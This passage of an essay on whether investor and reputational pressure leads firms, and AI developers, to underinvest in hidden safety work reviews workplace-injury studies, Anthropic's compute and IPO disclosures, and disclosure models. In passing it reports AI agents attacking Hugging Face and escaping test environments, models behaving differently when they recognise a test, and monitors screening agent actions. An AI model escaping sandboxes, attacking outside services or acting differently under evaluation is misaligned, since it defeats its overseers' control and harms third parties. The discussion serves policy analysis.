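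Financial analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses them. eBay's shares dropped 22% when its profit per share for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast. A company heading for a narrow miss therefore has a strong reason to cut spending, so companies that only just reach their forecasts are more likely than others to have made last-minute cuts.

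*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used American workplace records from 2002 to 2011 to compare injuries at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with injuries at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second. The rate was about 12% higher in the first group, and the difference remained between 5% and 15% after adjusting for other differences between companies.

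*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) links the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to cuts in discretionary spending, which may include training and supervision. The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker where injuries were more costly to the company: in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries add more to the cost of workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, since governments often turn away bidders with poor safety records. This fits the idea that managers cut spending when they won't soon be penalised for it. But the researchers think some managers lose sight of safety while chasing a target, whereas managers in Stein's model act more deliberately.

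The comparison cannot prove that forecasts cause injuries, because something else, such as a surge in orders, could both lift profits just over the forecast and exhaust the workforce. A shortage of cash is a less likely explanation, because the group with fewer injuries includes companies that missed their forecasts, which would usually have had less money to spare.

### More analysts, fewer injuries

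*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, based on 31,336 yearly records from American workplaces over the same period. This is the opposite of what one might expect if forecasts lead managers to cut safety. The average workplace had 7.75 injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. Moving from a company a quarter of the way up the ranking by number of analysts to one three quarters of the way up reduced this rate by 1.27, or 16%.

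The 16% figure does not adjust for lasting differences between companies, and well-run companies may both attract analysts and have fewer injuries. The estimated effect varies about fourfold between versions of the analysis. Bradley and his co-authors therefore also studied 16 closures and mergers of brokerage firms, through which companies lost some of their analysts for reasons unrelated to safety. Injury rates at the affected workplaces rose by 33% relative to similar workplaces, with estimates ranging from 21% to 44% depending on how the researchers matched workplaces.

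The direction of this effect is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. A company typically loses one analyst in a closure or merger, yet the estimated effect is twice as large as the difference between companies with few analysts and companies with many.

Bradley and colleagues also reproduced Caskey and Ozel's result. In the same data, companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries, while companies with more analysts had fewer. Both can be true because analysts do more than set profit targets. Companies with more analysts discuss safety more often in calls with investors and are more likely to tie executives' pay to it. Managers are under pressure to meet profit forecasts through visible performance, but analysts who ask about injuries make safety more visible too. An analyst of AI companies who asked only about benchmark scores would add to the pressure for visible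 performance without making safety more visible.

The published version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports a stronger relationship between coverage and safety at companies with weak internal governance, where analysts' oversight presumably adds more.

### When a company leaves or joins the stock market

When a private equity firm buys a listed company and takes it off the stock market, the company's managers no longer have to meet public forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched 244 such companies, bought between 1997 and 2007, to records of injuries at their workplaces. Relative to similar workplaces, injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before the purchase to the four years after. Buyouts usually leave a company with more debt, so relief from a cash shortage probably does not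 explain the fall.

After buyouts, workplace injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, whose shareholders had traded often, or whose accounting adjustments had raised reported profits. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues took this as evidence that buyouts relieve pressure for short-term results. By 2020 they called any conclusion about such pressure speculative. Buyers choose which companies to acquire and change much else about them, and executives told the researchers that closer monitoring and a return to core operations had made workplaces safer.

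The finding about analysts also fits awkwardly with Bradley and his co-authors' finding that injuries rise when analysts leave. Perhaps the new owners watch operations more closely than the analysts did, so the company still faces scrutiny even though it no longer has public targets.

In *Production and Externalities*, Chen and Wittry (2026) found that when a privately owned coal company became a listed one, output at its mines rose by 11% and safety violations by 33%. Violations also rose per tonne of coal, so the mines had not just become more efficient. Chen and Wittry argue that scattered shareholders find it hard to monitor managers and pay them for results instead, which encourages managers to push each mine too hard. Holmström and Milgrom described the same problem, in which rewarding measurable work draws effort away from work that is harder to measure.

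Joining the stock market changes many things at once, so the researchers looked for a case in which only the monitoring changed. In the mid-2010s, California and Norway made two large public investors sell their shares in companies that mined thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. The orders did not cover companies mining coal for steel. Output and violations then rose only at the thermal coal companies, which also raised the profit targets for their managers' bonuses. The main doubt is whether the two groups would have followed the same path without the orders, since climate politics put pressure on thermal coal in other ways.

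In the wider sample, the increases were smaller at companies with independent boards or committed large shareholders, and where unions or safety inspectors were stronger. Outside scrutiny again improved safety when observers could see more than profits.

### Shortage of cash or shortage of time

The first evidence for a simpler explanation comes from airlines. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year.

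This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but Rose found a larger and more precise effect when comparing each airline with itself in other years. That counts against the idea that good managers make airlines both more profitable and safer. The effect appeared mainly at the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose could not tell whether airlines cut safety because they lacked money, because owners close to bankruptcy had little left to lose, or because a reputation for safety had become less valuable to them. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) also found an inverse relationship, using more years of data from after the industry's deregulation in 1978.

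Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University disputes that the relationship is a straight line. According to BYU, Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for each 10% that profits were above or below the target. Lack of money alone does not explain this pattern, because it would have made the airlines furthest below their targets the most dangerous.

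Madsen's result resembles Caskey and Ozel's, but Madsen's targets are based on an airline's own recent performance, not analysts' forecasts, and the data include airlines without listed shares. People may therefore take risks to reach a target even when no investor set it. For an AI developer, the target could be a launch date or a rival's benchmark score.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) provide stronger evidence that a company's cash affects worker safety in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They studied three events that suddenly changed how much cash some American companies had: a tax holiday on foreign profits in 2004, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut injuries by about 8% to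 12%. The events affected largely different companies, so an alternative explanation would have to account for all three results.

Debt had a similar effect: a one-standard-deviation increase led to about 6% more injuries the following year. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small and that it did not allow for lasting differences between companies.

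*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks the conditions of a loan and its creditors gain more control. These creditors watch the company closely, but they focus on its costs. This is further evidence that scrutiny can harm safety when the people doing it have other goals.

The cash and hidden-effort explanations overlap. Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is especially likely to be cut when a company is short of money, because the benefits of safety are slow to appear and hard to evaluate. They add that serious accidents are so rare that managers struggle to justify safety spending to investors. If investors could judge safety work better, they might finance it.

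More money does not always make workplaces safer, however. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines over three decades. When the world price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, the mine's injury rate rose by 0.15% and its violations of safety rules by 0.13%. A higher price brings in cash, but it also raises the value of the output lost to each hour of training or repairs.

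To separate the effects of available cash and lost production on safety, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose parent company also mined other metals. When the price of another mine's metal rose, the parent had more cash to share, but stopping work at the first mine cost no more than before, and injuries at the first mine fell. The research shows that both money and the value of lost production affect safety, even if managers are not trying to impress investors.

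A well-funded leading AI developer is more like a mine in a boom than an airline close to bankruptcy, because it can afford more safety staff but loses revenue from a valuable model during each month of extra testing.

### Research budgets and the dispute over short-termism

Studies of long-term investment test Stein's argument more directly. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) describes a survey of American finance executives that Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal published in 2005. About 90% of the executives reported pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and almost half said they would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss analysts' forecasts. What executives say they would do may differ from what they actually do.

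Terry checks this against the accounts of about 1,500 listed American companies from 1990 to 2018. Far more of them reported earnings just above analysts' forecasts than just below. Research and development spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. The companies that just met it also had slower growth in new patents over the next four years, so the difference was not just in how accountants labelled the spending.

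Managers had reasons to avoid a miss. Chief executives and finance chiefs earned 3.6% more if their company narrowly met its forecast than if it narrowly missed, and they were less likely to leave the next year. Terry warns that none of these comparisons shows cause and effect, because companies near the line can influence whether they meet the forecast. A company with a stronger business can more easily make the cuts needed to meet it.

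Investment in buildings and equipment did not differ reliably between the two groups. This fits Stein's view that managers protect investments that outsiders can see, but accounting rules could also explain it. A company must subtract research spending from this year's profit, while it spreads the cost of a new building over many years. Companies also publish their total research spending, so Terry's result shows that managers cut spending that lowers current profit, not necessarily spending that investors cannot see. Salaries for safety researchers lower current profit in the same way.

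Dessaint and colleagues come closer to testing whether it matters that investors cannot see spending. They estimated how far ahead companies in each industry plan by collecting phrases such as "five-year business plan" from the filings of 3,925 companies. They also measured how well analysts predicted near-term and long-term profits. When long-term forecasts were more informative, companies in industries with long projects invested relatively more. The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price. It mostly disappeared at companies that reported their accounts quickly or published their investment plans, as one would expect if the problem were that investors could not see the investment.

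The quality of forecasts in this study varies only from year to year, so other changes in the economy could have affected companies with long projects at the same time. Companies also choose how much to disclose. But the same shift appeared within companies that operated in several industries. They moved money towards their longer-term divisions when long-range forecasts improved, which a general change in a company's fortunes would not explain.

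The economist Steven Kaplan and the legal scholar Mark Roe think critics exaggerate short-termism. Kaplan points out that people have accused American companies of it since about 1980. He argues that neglected investment should have damaged profits by now, but profits have stayed high. Roe notes that spending on research has grown and that investors put high values on companies that earn little today but may earn a great deal later.

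These are good arguments against a large, general decline in investment, but weaker ones against cuts to particular kinds of work that investors cannot see, because total research spending can rise while such work shrinks. The effect may also be too small to show up in national figures. Terry estimates that pressure to meet forecasts slows American economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, which is consistent with Kaplan's view of corporate profits.

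In Terry's model, profit targets even benefit owners. Managers enjoy running large research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them, so the targets restrain them and raise the value of the company by about 1%. The public loses because the research would have benefited other companies and customers, so research spending is too low for society but not for the owners. If an AI developer's managers cared more about preventing harm than its owners did, the owners might welcome pressure for quick results for the same reason, and seeing the safety budget would not make them want a larger one.

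### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

A rise in workplace injuries is easier to detect than a rise in severe AI accidents because injuries are much more common. Suppose a company with 10,000 workers normally has about 370 injuries a year, or one for every 27 workers. If it cuts safety spending and the rate rises to one in 24, it will have about 417. That increase is more than twice the usual random variation, so an attentive outsider could notice it within a year. Now suppose an AI developer's cuts raise its annual risk of a severe accident by the same proportion, from 1% to about 1.12%. Outsiders would need about 37,000 years of records to detect that increase as clearly.

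Injuries also bring insurance claims and fines within months, and Caskey and Ozel found that pressure to meet forecasts led to fewer additional injuries where such costs were higher. But a developer that skips a test for a rare danger will usually face no such costs.

Some evidence from coal mining suggests that managers treat spending differently when investors cannot see it. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 American mines and compared the same mine under private and listed owners. Under listed owners, coal output per hour of work rose by 13%. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, but the study found no increase in the most dangerous kind. Deaths still rose about fourfold relative to the average mine, apparently because managers had taken on risks that were unlikely to cause accidents but sometimes did.

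All of these effects occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think shareholders of listed companies cannot tell in such years whether poor results come from bad luck or bad management, so managers try hard to look productive. A private owner is close enough to the business to tell the difference. The cash that mines lose when prices fall is a less likely explanation, because private mines faced the same prices and listed companies can usually raise money more easily.

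Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing signal jamming with safety, though listed companies did not acquire mines at random. The effect also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, so it may instead arise because private owners take better care of workers who are also their neighbours. That explanation may not apply to AI developers, whose potential victims could live anywhere.

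A company has more reason to prevent an AI disaster than an injury such as a broken arm, because a single disaster could destroy the company. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so its owners have no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that bankrupts it and one ten times worse. Trout adds that the founders of young AI companies tend to be overconfident, which would make them discount dangers they have never experienced.

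People take rare dangers more seriously after seeing one. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%, while productivity fell by 11%. Evidently, the mines could have operated more safely all along by accepting lower productivity. AI developers might respond similarly to a disaster at a rival, but only after the harm had happened.

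Because severe harm is rare, hidden cuts are probably more tempting for AI developers than for the companies in these studies, and the size of the effect is almost impossible to measure. Rose had data on nearly 1,000 airline accidents and still could not explain why less profitable airlines had more of them.

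## What AI developers have disclosed about their safety effort

Looking at what AI developers put into safety is more direct than counting accidents, but developers publish few figures. Anthropic published one of the most informative on 17 September 2026, five days after its chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

### Anthropic's figure of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

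Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Reuters' Aditya Soni reported that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gave 12% as the share of all research computing used by AI-driven research, whatever its purpose. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described a range of 6% to 12% for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. If Soni is right, safety's share of other research must have been below 6%, whereas the figure EconoTimes describes doesn't measure safety work. Reuters and EconoTimes both put safety's overall share at 6%, but the 12% is too uncertain to rely on.

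The 6% is also a share of research computing only, which excludes the computing power that serves customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a developer that spends 66% of all its computing power on capability research. If that developer gave 6% of its research computing to safety and the rest to capability, safety would get about 4% of the total.

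### Work that serves both safety and capability

Soni reported that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted as capability work any computing power that advanced safety and capability equally. This rule can make a large difference to the reported safety share. For example, a developer might use 100 units of computing power for research, with 6 mainly serving safety, 80 mainly serving capability, and 14 serving both equally. Its safety share would be 6 percent under this rule, but 20 percent if the shared units counted as safety.

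| How the developer counts work that serves both equally | Published safety share |
|---|---|
| As capability (Anthropic's rule) | 6% |
| Half as each | 13% |
| As safety | 20% |

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also favour a strict rule when the aim is to limit capability research, because companies could relabel capability work to avoid the limit under a generous one. A strict rule also suits the question of underinvestment, because developers have commercial reasons to do safety work that makes their models more capable. The work left in the 6% is therefore closer to the kind they might neglect.

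But computing power is an incomplete measure of safety effort. Anthropic notes that some safety research relies more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Reviewing worrying test results or guarding against theft may take many staff but little computing power. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing power as negligible, which makes sense for slowing capability research but would leave out much of a developer's safety effort.

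A single week also cannot show a trend. If a developer normally gives safety 6 units out of 100 and then starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share falls to 4% even though the developer has cut no safety work. Anthropic's sample week ended just before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own systems and found that its agents had also escaped a test environment, so its priorities may have changed since. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, but even a long series from one company would not show what its rivals do.

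The figures for oversight are even harder to interpret. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed a lot. Mint reported that a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that staff looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. Outsiders can tell from these figures that Anthropic does a lot of monitoring, but not how much harm the monitoring prevents.

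Anthropic also shows outside experts some information that it keeps from everyone else. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible in a race, and it means that even a developer with nothing embarrassing to hide will withhold some information from outsiders.

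### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October. Companies must disclose risks to prospective investors, and Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, used 38 pages of a prospectus of similar length. Page count is poor evidence of safety effort, however, because a company can also list risks to protect itself from lawsuits.

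In a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. The draft gave no figure for safety spending, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out, and none seems to have emerged from the October filing either. Investors therefore know how much Anthropic has promised to pay for computing power over the next decade, but not how much it spends on safety.

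Safety is also part of Anthropic's brand. The company told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company" to AI's risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risks it lists include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A developer that markets itself as careful has more to lose from a scandal than one that does not, so Anthropic has a stronger reason to prevent visible failures, but not to do safety work that nobody would notice was missing.

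The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward heavy safety spending, it would have had a reason to advertise the amount. It did not disclose the amount, which suggests that it did not expect such a reward, although it may simply have wanted to keep its budget from rivals. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that AI companies' calls for caution instead seemed intended to win over investors before the listings. Both could be right if investors like to hear that a company is careful but do not want to pay much for safety.

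In the filing, Anthropic discusses safety as a business risk mostly in terms of how failures would harm the company itself. It warns that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safeguards in place. It also warns that it may discover dangerous abilities only after releasing a model and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", as The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes. These potential losses give the company a private reason to work on safety.

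Other warnings concern harm that no single company would fully pay for. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Trout made the same point about nuclear plants. CBS News reports a further warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If the developer and its insurers could not pay for all the damage, the victims would bear the rest.

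Anthropic also admits that it can't fully check its AI models, because they may recognise a test and behave differently. It therefore knows how much effort it has made but can't be sure how safe the result is. This puts it between the developers in signalling models and the manager in Holmström's model.

### Whose opinion matters after the listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Until then, its managers had to impress a limited number of large investors, who could ask for information before investing billions. Now anyone can buy the shares, and most buyers will know only what the company publishes. Chen and Wittry found that coal mines committed more safety violations after a similar change in ownership.

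Anthropic's founders have more protection than most managers of listed companies. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public | Ordinary votes, with a share of profits |
| N | Google, Amazon and a public benefit fund, among others | No votes, but a share of profits |
| F | The founders, collectively | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
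| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of directors who will form a majority of the board |
| E | Employees, mainly in proportion to shares pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders on ordinary matters. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. In Bebchuk and Levit's model, managers who are hard to replace sacrifice less long-term value, so the founders' control should reduce the temptation to cut safety work that outsiders cannot see.

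However, votes don't remove the temptation that Stein describes, which depends on how much managers gain from a higher share price. If the managers in the earlier example sold 2% of their shares each year instead of 10%, the last dollar they borrowed from the future would cost the company $1.23 rather than $1.83, which is still more than the ideal $1.10. Employees who want to sell shares, or give them to charity, also benefit from a high price.

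At the end of June Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in the first half of the year its operations brought in more cash than they used. That would let it ignore investors' opinions for a while. But The New Republic puts its commitments to buy computing power at $475 billion over the next decade, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Unless revenue grows fast enough to cover these commitments, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors, who will again judge it by its latest models.

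Customers may have as much influence as shareholders, because the founders can outvote shareholders who want faster releases but can't stop customers from switching to a better model. The New Republic reports that two large customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was part of staying at the frontier.

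On 14 and 15 September, just after Amodei's call, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in market value. Hindustan Times reported that traders worried slower development would mean less spending on chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI stressed that their companies would not cut investment, and as traders became enthusiastic about a new Meta product. The episode shows that investors care about the industry's spending, but it isn't evidence that they would think less of one developer for putting more of its budget into safety.

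### What other developers have disclosed

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to study how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Arbel, the team received 1% to 2%.

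OpenAI's 20% is not comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because OpenAI promised one team a fixed amount of computing power, whereas Anthropic measured a week's use across all its research. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be 2.5% of what it had in 2026. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still used only a small share of its computing power for safety.

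OpenAI's more recent disclosures are mostly about capability and incidents. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's scale, where lower is better, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

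Publishing perplexity scores probably disadvantaged OpenAI, but the scores do not show how much computing power it devotes to safety. Publishing them could even add to the pressure to cut safety spending, as a more accurate benchmark score did in the earlier budget example. Mowshowitz also warns in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores are hard to compare between companies because their data and the way their models break up text differ.

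In September OpenAI began publishing regular reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six cases. Incident reports are hard to compare between companies, because the company that looks hardest for problems will find the most. Google and Meta also disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments, but only after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had prompted companies to check. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI in two months, some of which became public through outside researchers or the Australian prime minister.

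Former employees can reveal more about hidden work. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thinks that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the problem lies in their culture more than in any particular rule. Writing the reports let Robinson see both what OpenAI published and the work behind it. But people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, and Robinson did not quantify what was missing.

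Outsiders have more opinions than measurements of safety effort at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute's experts rely partly on what companies choose to tell them. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited each company to "showcase additional information" about its practices for the experts to consider. A company that answers fully may get a better grade than an equally careful one that doesn't.

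Counts of published safety research have a similar weakness. A developer can publish many papers while neglecting security, or do valuable work that it keeps secret because publication would help rivals or criminals. A large count is evidence of visible safety work, which the signalling models predict developers may do too much of.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that shows how far people can disagree when they judge a developer by its public acts. Amodei pointed to delaying Mythos, strictly filtering requests about biology, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's AI safety law. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow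 down or stop on its own. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic gave up a good deal in Amodei's examples, but that circumstances forced it to act in several of them.

Both lists can be accurate, because a company may accept large losses for some kinds of safety while racing on capability. Outsiders cannot determine which matters more. Neither list could include safety work that Anthropic did or dropped without disclosing it.

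### Whether 6% is too little

A low published share does not by itself show underinvestment. In the earlier budget example, the developer spends a share k/(0.5 + φ) of its budget on safety, where φ is the reputational weight and k, which was 0.4, reflects how much the developer loses from incidents. If k were 0.03 and outsiders already knew the developer's ability, so that φ was zero, it would spend 6%, the same as if outsiders could see everything. If k were 0.06 and φ were 0.5, it would also spend 6%, but it would spend 12% if outsiders could see everything, so it underinvests by half.

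Social underinvestment is no easier to judge, because the best level of investment depends on how dangerous AI is and how much further safety research would help. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that can take extra computing power for safety either from customers or from capability research. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it is 75% at full speed, and to 14% if it is 25%.

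Reductions this large would make extra safety research very valuable, and taking the computing power from customers would not delay new capabilities. But Gan assumes the starting probabilities and how quickly safety research produces results. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, or that current safety research will not help with future models, could accept Gan's mathematics and still think 6% was enough.

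Voluntary figures may also overstate the industry's average safety effort. Suppose five developers give safety 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their research computing, and only those at 6% or above publish. The published average would be 8%, although the true average is 6%. Anthropic's figure could therefore be relatively high for the industry, but it could also be ordinary, since Anthropic used a strict counting rule and may disclose more than its rivals for other reasons. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish comparable measurements, but acknowledges that no standard method exists.

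### Facts that would separate the four answers

Better evidence would have to show how safety spending changes, and which kinds change, rather than how large it is in one week. The table lists findings that would help choose between the four answers.

| Answer | Finding that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation makes developers work harder, including on safety | Developers do more hidden safety work when outsiders are less sure of their ability | A developer's own safety failures have no effect on its funding, sales or recruitment |
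| Developers cut hidden safety work to look capable | Hidden work shrinks before launches and funding rounds, while visible work does not | Hidden work stays the same after outsiders become able to check it |
| Developers do too much visible safety work | Published tests multiply without changing any decision | Published tests often lead to repairs or delays |
| Competition and unpaid harm matter more | Safety spending falls when rivals catch up, even where outsiders can check it | Spending does not change with competition or liability |

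If Anthropic keeps publishing its measurements, they could provide part of this evidence. A fall in the share of computing power used for safety before each big launch would fit both signal jamming and competition, because a developer might move computing power to capability either to look capable or to avoid losing customers. Signal jamming should mainly reduce safety work that outsiders cannot see, whereas pressure to beat a rival should also reduce visible work that slows the developer down. To help distinguish the two, Anthropic would have to report visible and hidden safety work separately rather than as a single percentage, and someone outside the company would have to check the hidden part.

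## Whether disclosure would correct the problem

If developers neglect safety because outsiders know too little, disclosure could be a remedy. In theory, its effect depends on whether a law or an auditor reveals a developer's ability, its effort or the harm its models do.

### Revealing ability

If an independent expert measures a developer's ability and publishes the result, outsiders rely less on other evidence, so φ falls. When that evidence is a benchmark score, as in the budget example, the developer gains less by moving money from safety to capability. But when it is a safety record, as in Holmström's model applied to safety, the developer gains less by working to improve it. The table assumes that ability and luck both have a variance of 1.

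| Variance of noise in the expert's measurement | φ | Safety spending when outsiders judge by a benchmark score | Safety effort when outsiders judge by a safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different abilities. A developer judged by benchmarks wants to look good at building powerful models, while one judged by its safety record wants to look good at preventing harm. It would therefore be best to publish evidence of how well a developer builds powerful models and let outsiders infer from results how well it prevents harm.

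The expert must measure ability itself, rather than another result that the developer can improve by spending more on capabilities. In the budget example, a second benchmark as noisy as the first would reduce safety spending from 0.40 to 0.34, because capability spending would raise both scores. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is closer to a measure of ability. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR used staff interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data. But the speed of improvement also depends on how much Anthropic spends. Rivals would also see such estimates, which could make a race safer or more dangerous.

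### Revealing effort

In the budget example, safety spending returns to 0.80 if outsiders can see exactly how the developer divides its money. They would learn much less from a published total, because a developer could raise it just by relabelling work that also makes its models more useful.

If outsiders reward a large safety budget, a developer may add whatever work is easiest to show them. Similarly, in Liu's model of officials, seeing effort can leave voters better or worse off than seeing only outcomes. Disclosing effort is therefore most useful when someone can judge what the effort achieved.

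### Revealing outcomes

Publishing outcomes rewards developers for preventing harm, however they do it, but outsiders need enough failures to learn from. Suppose a careful developer has two reportable incidents a year on average and a careless one has four. If outsiders initially think a developer is equally likely to be either, a year with two incidents raises their estimate of the chance that it is careful to 65%, and a year with four lowers it to 32%. In the earlier example of severe accidents, ten years without one raised that estimate to only 54%.

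However, a developer can report only the incidents it notices. A careless developer that has four incidents but notices only two will report the same number as a careful developer that has two and notices both. A reporting rule may therefore discourage developers from looking for problems.

Some failures go unnoticed even by the developer. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters at the time. A deadline for reporting incidents would not have revealed the gap any sooner.

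### Decisions and their consequences

In the model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005), the people who judge an expert benefit from seeing how the expert's decision turns out, but seeing the decision itself can hurt them. When they can see it, the expert may ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do.

Suppose a manager must decide whether to pause a training run, and 30% of runs are dangerous. Half of managers are able, and their tests are always right. The other managers' tests are right 60% of the time, and no manager knows which kind they are. After a warning, there is a 63% chance that the run is dangerous, so the manager should pause it.

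If outsiders see only whether decisions turn out to be right, managers do best by following their test results, and 80% of their decisions are right. If outsiders see only the decisions, a pause damages a manager's reputation, because less able managers have more false alarms. Rejecting a popular AI rule damaged a president's reputation in the same way in the earlier example.

A manager who cares only about reputation will then continue despite a warning, unless outsiders are likely to find out later whether the decision was right. In this example, they must find out at least 51% of the time. If every manager ignores warnings, only 70% of decisions are right, and outsiders learn nothing about which managers are able.

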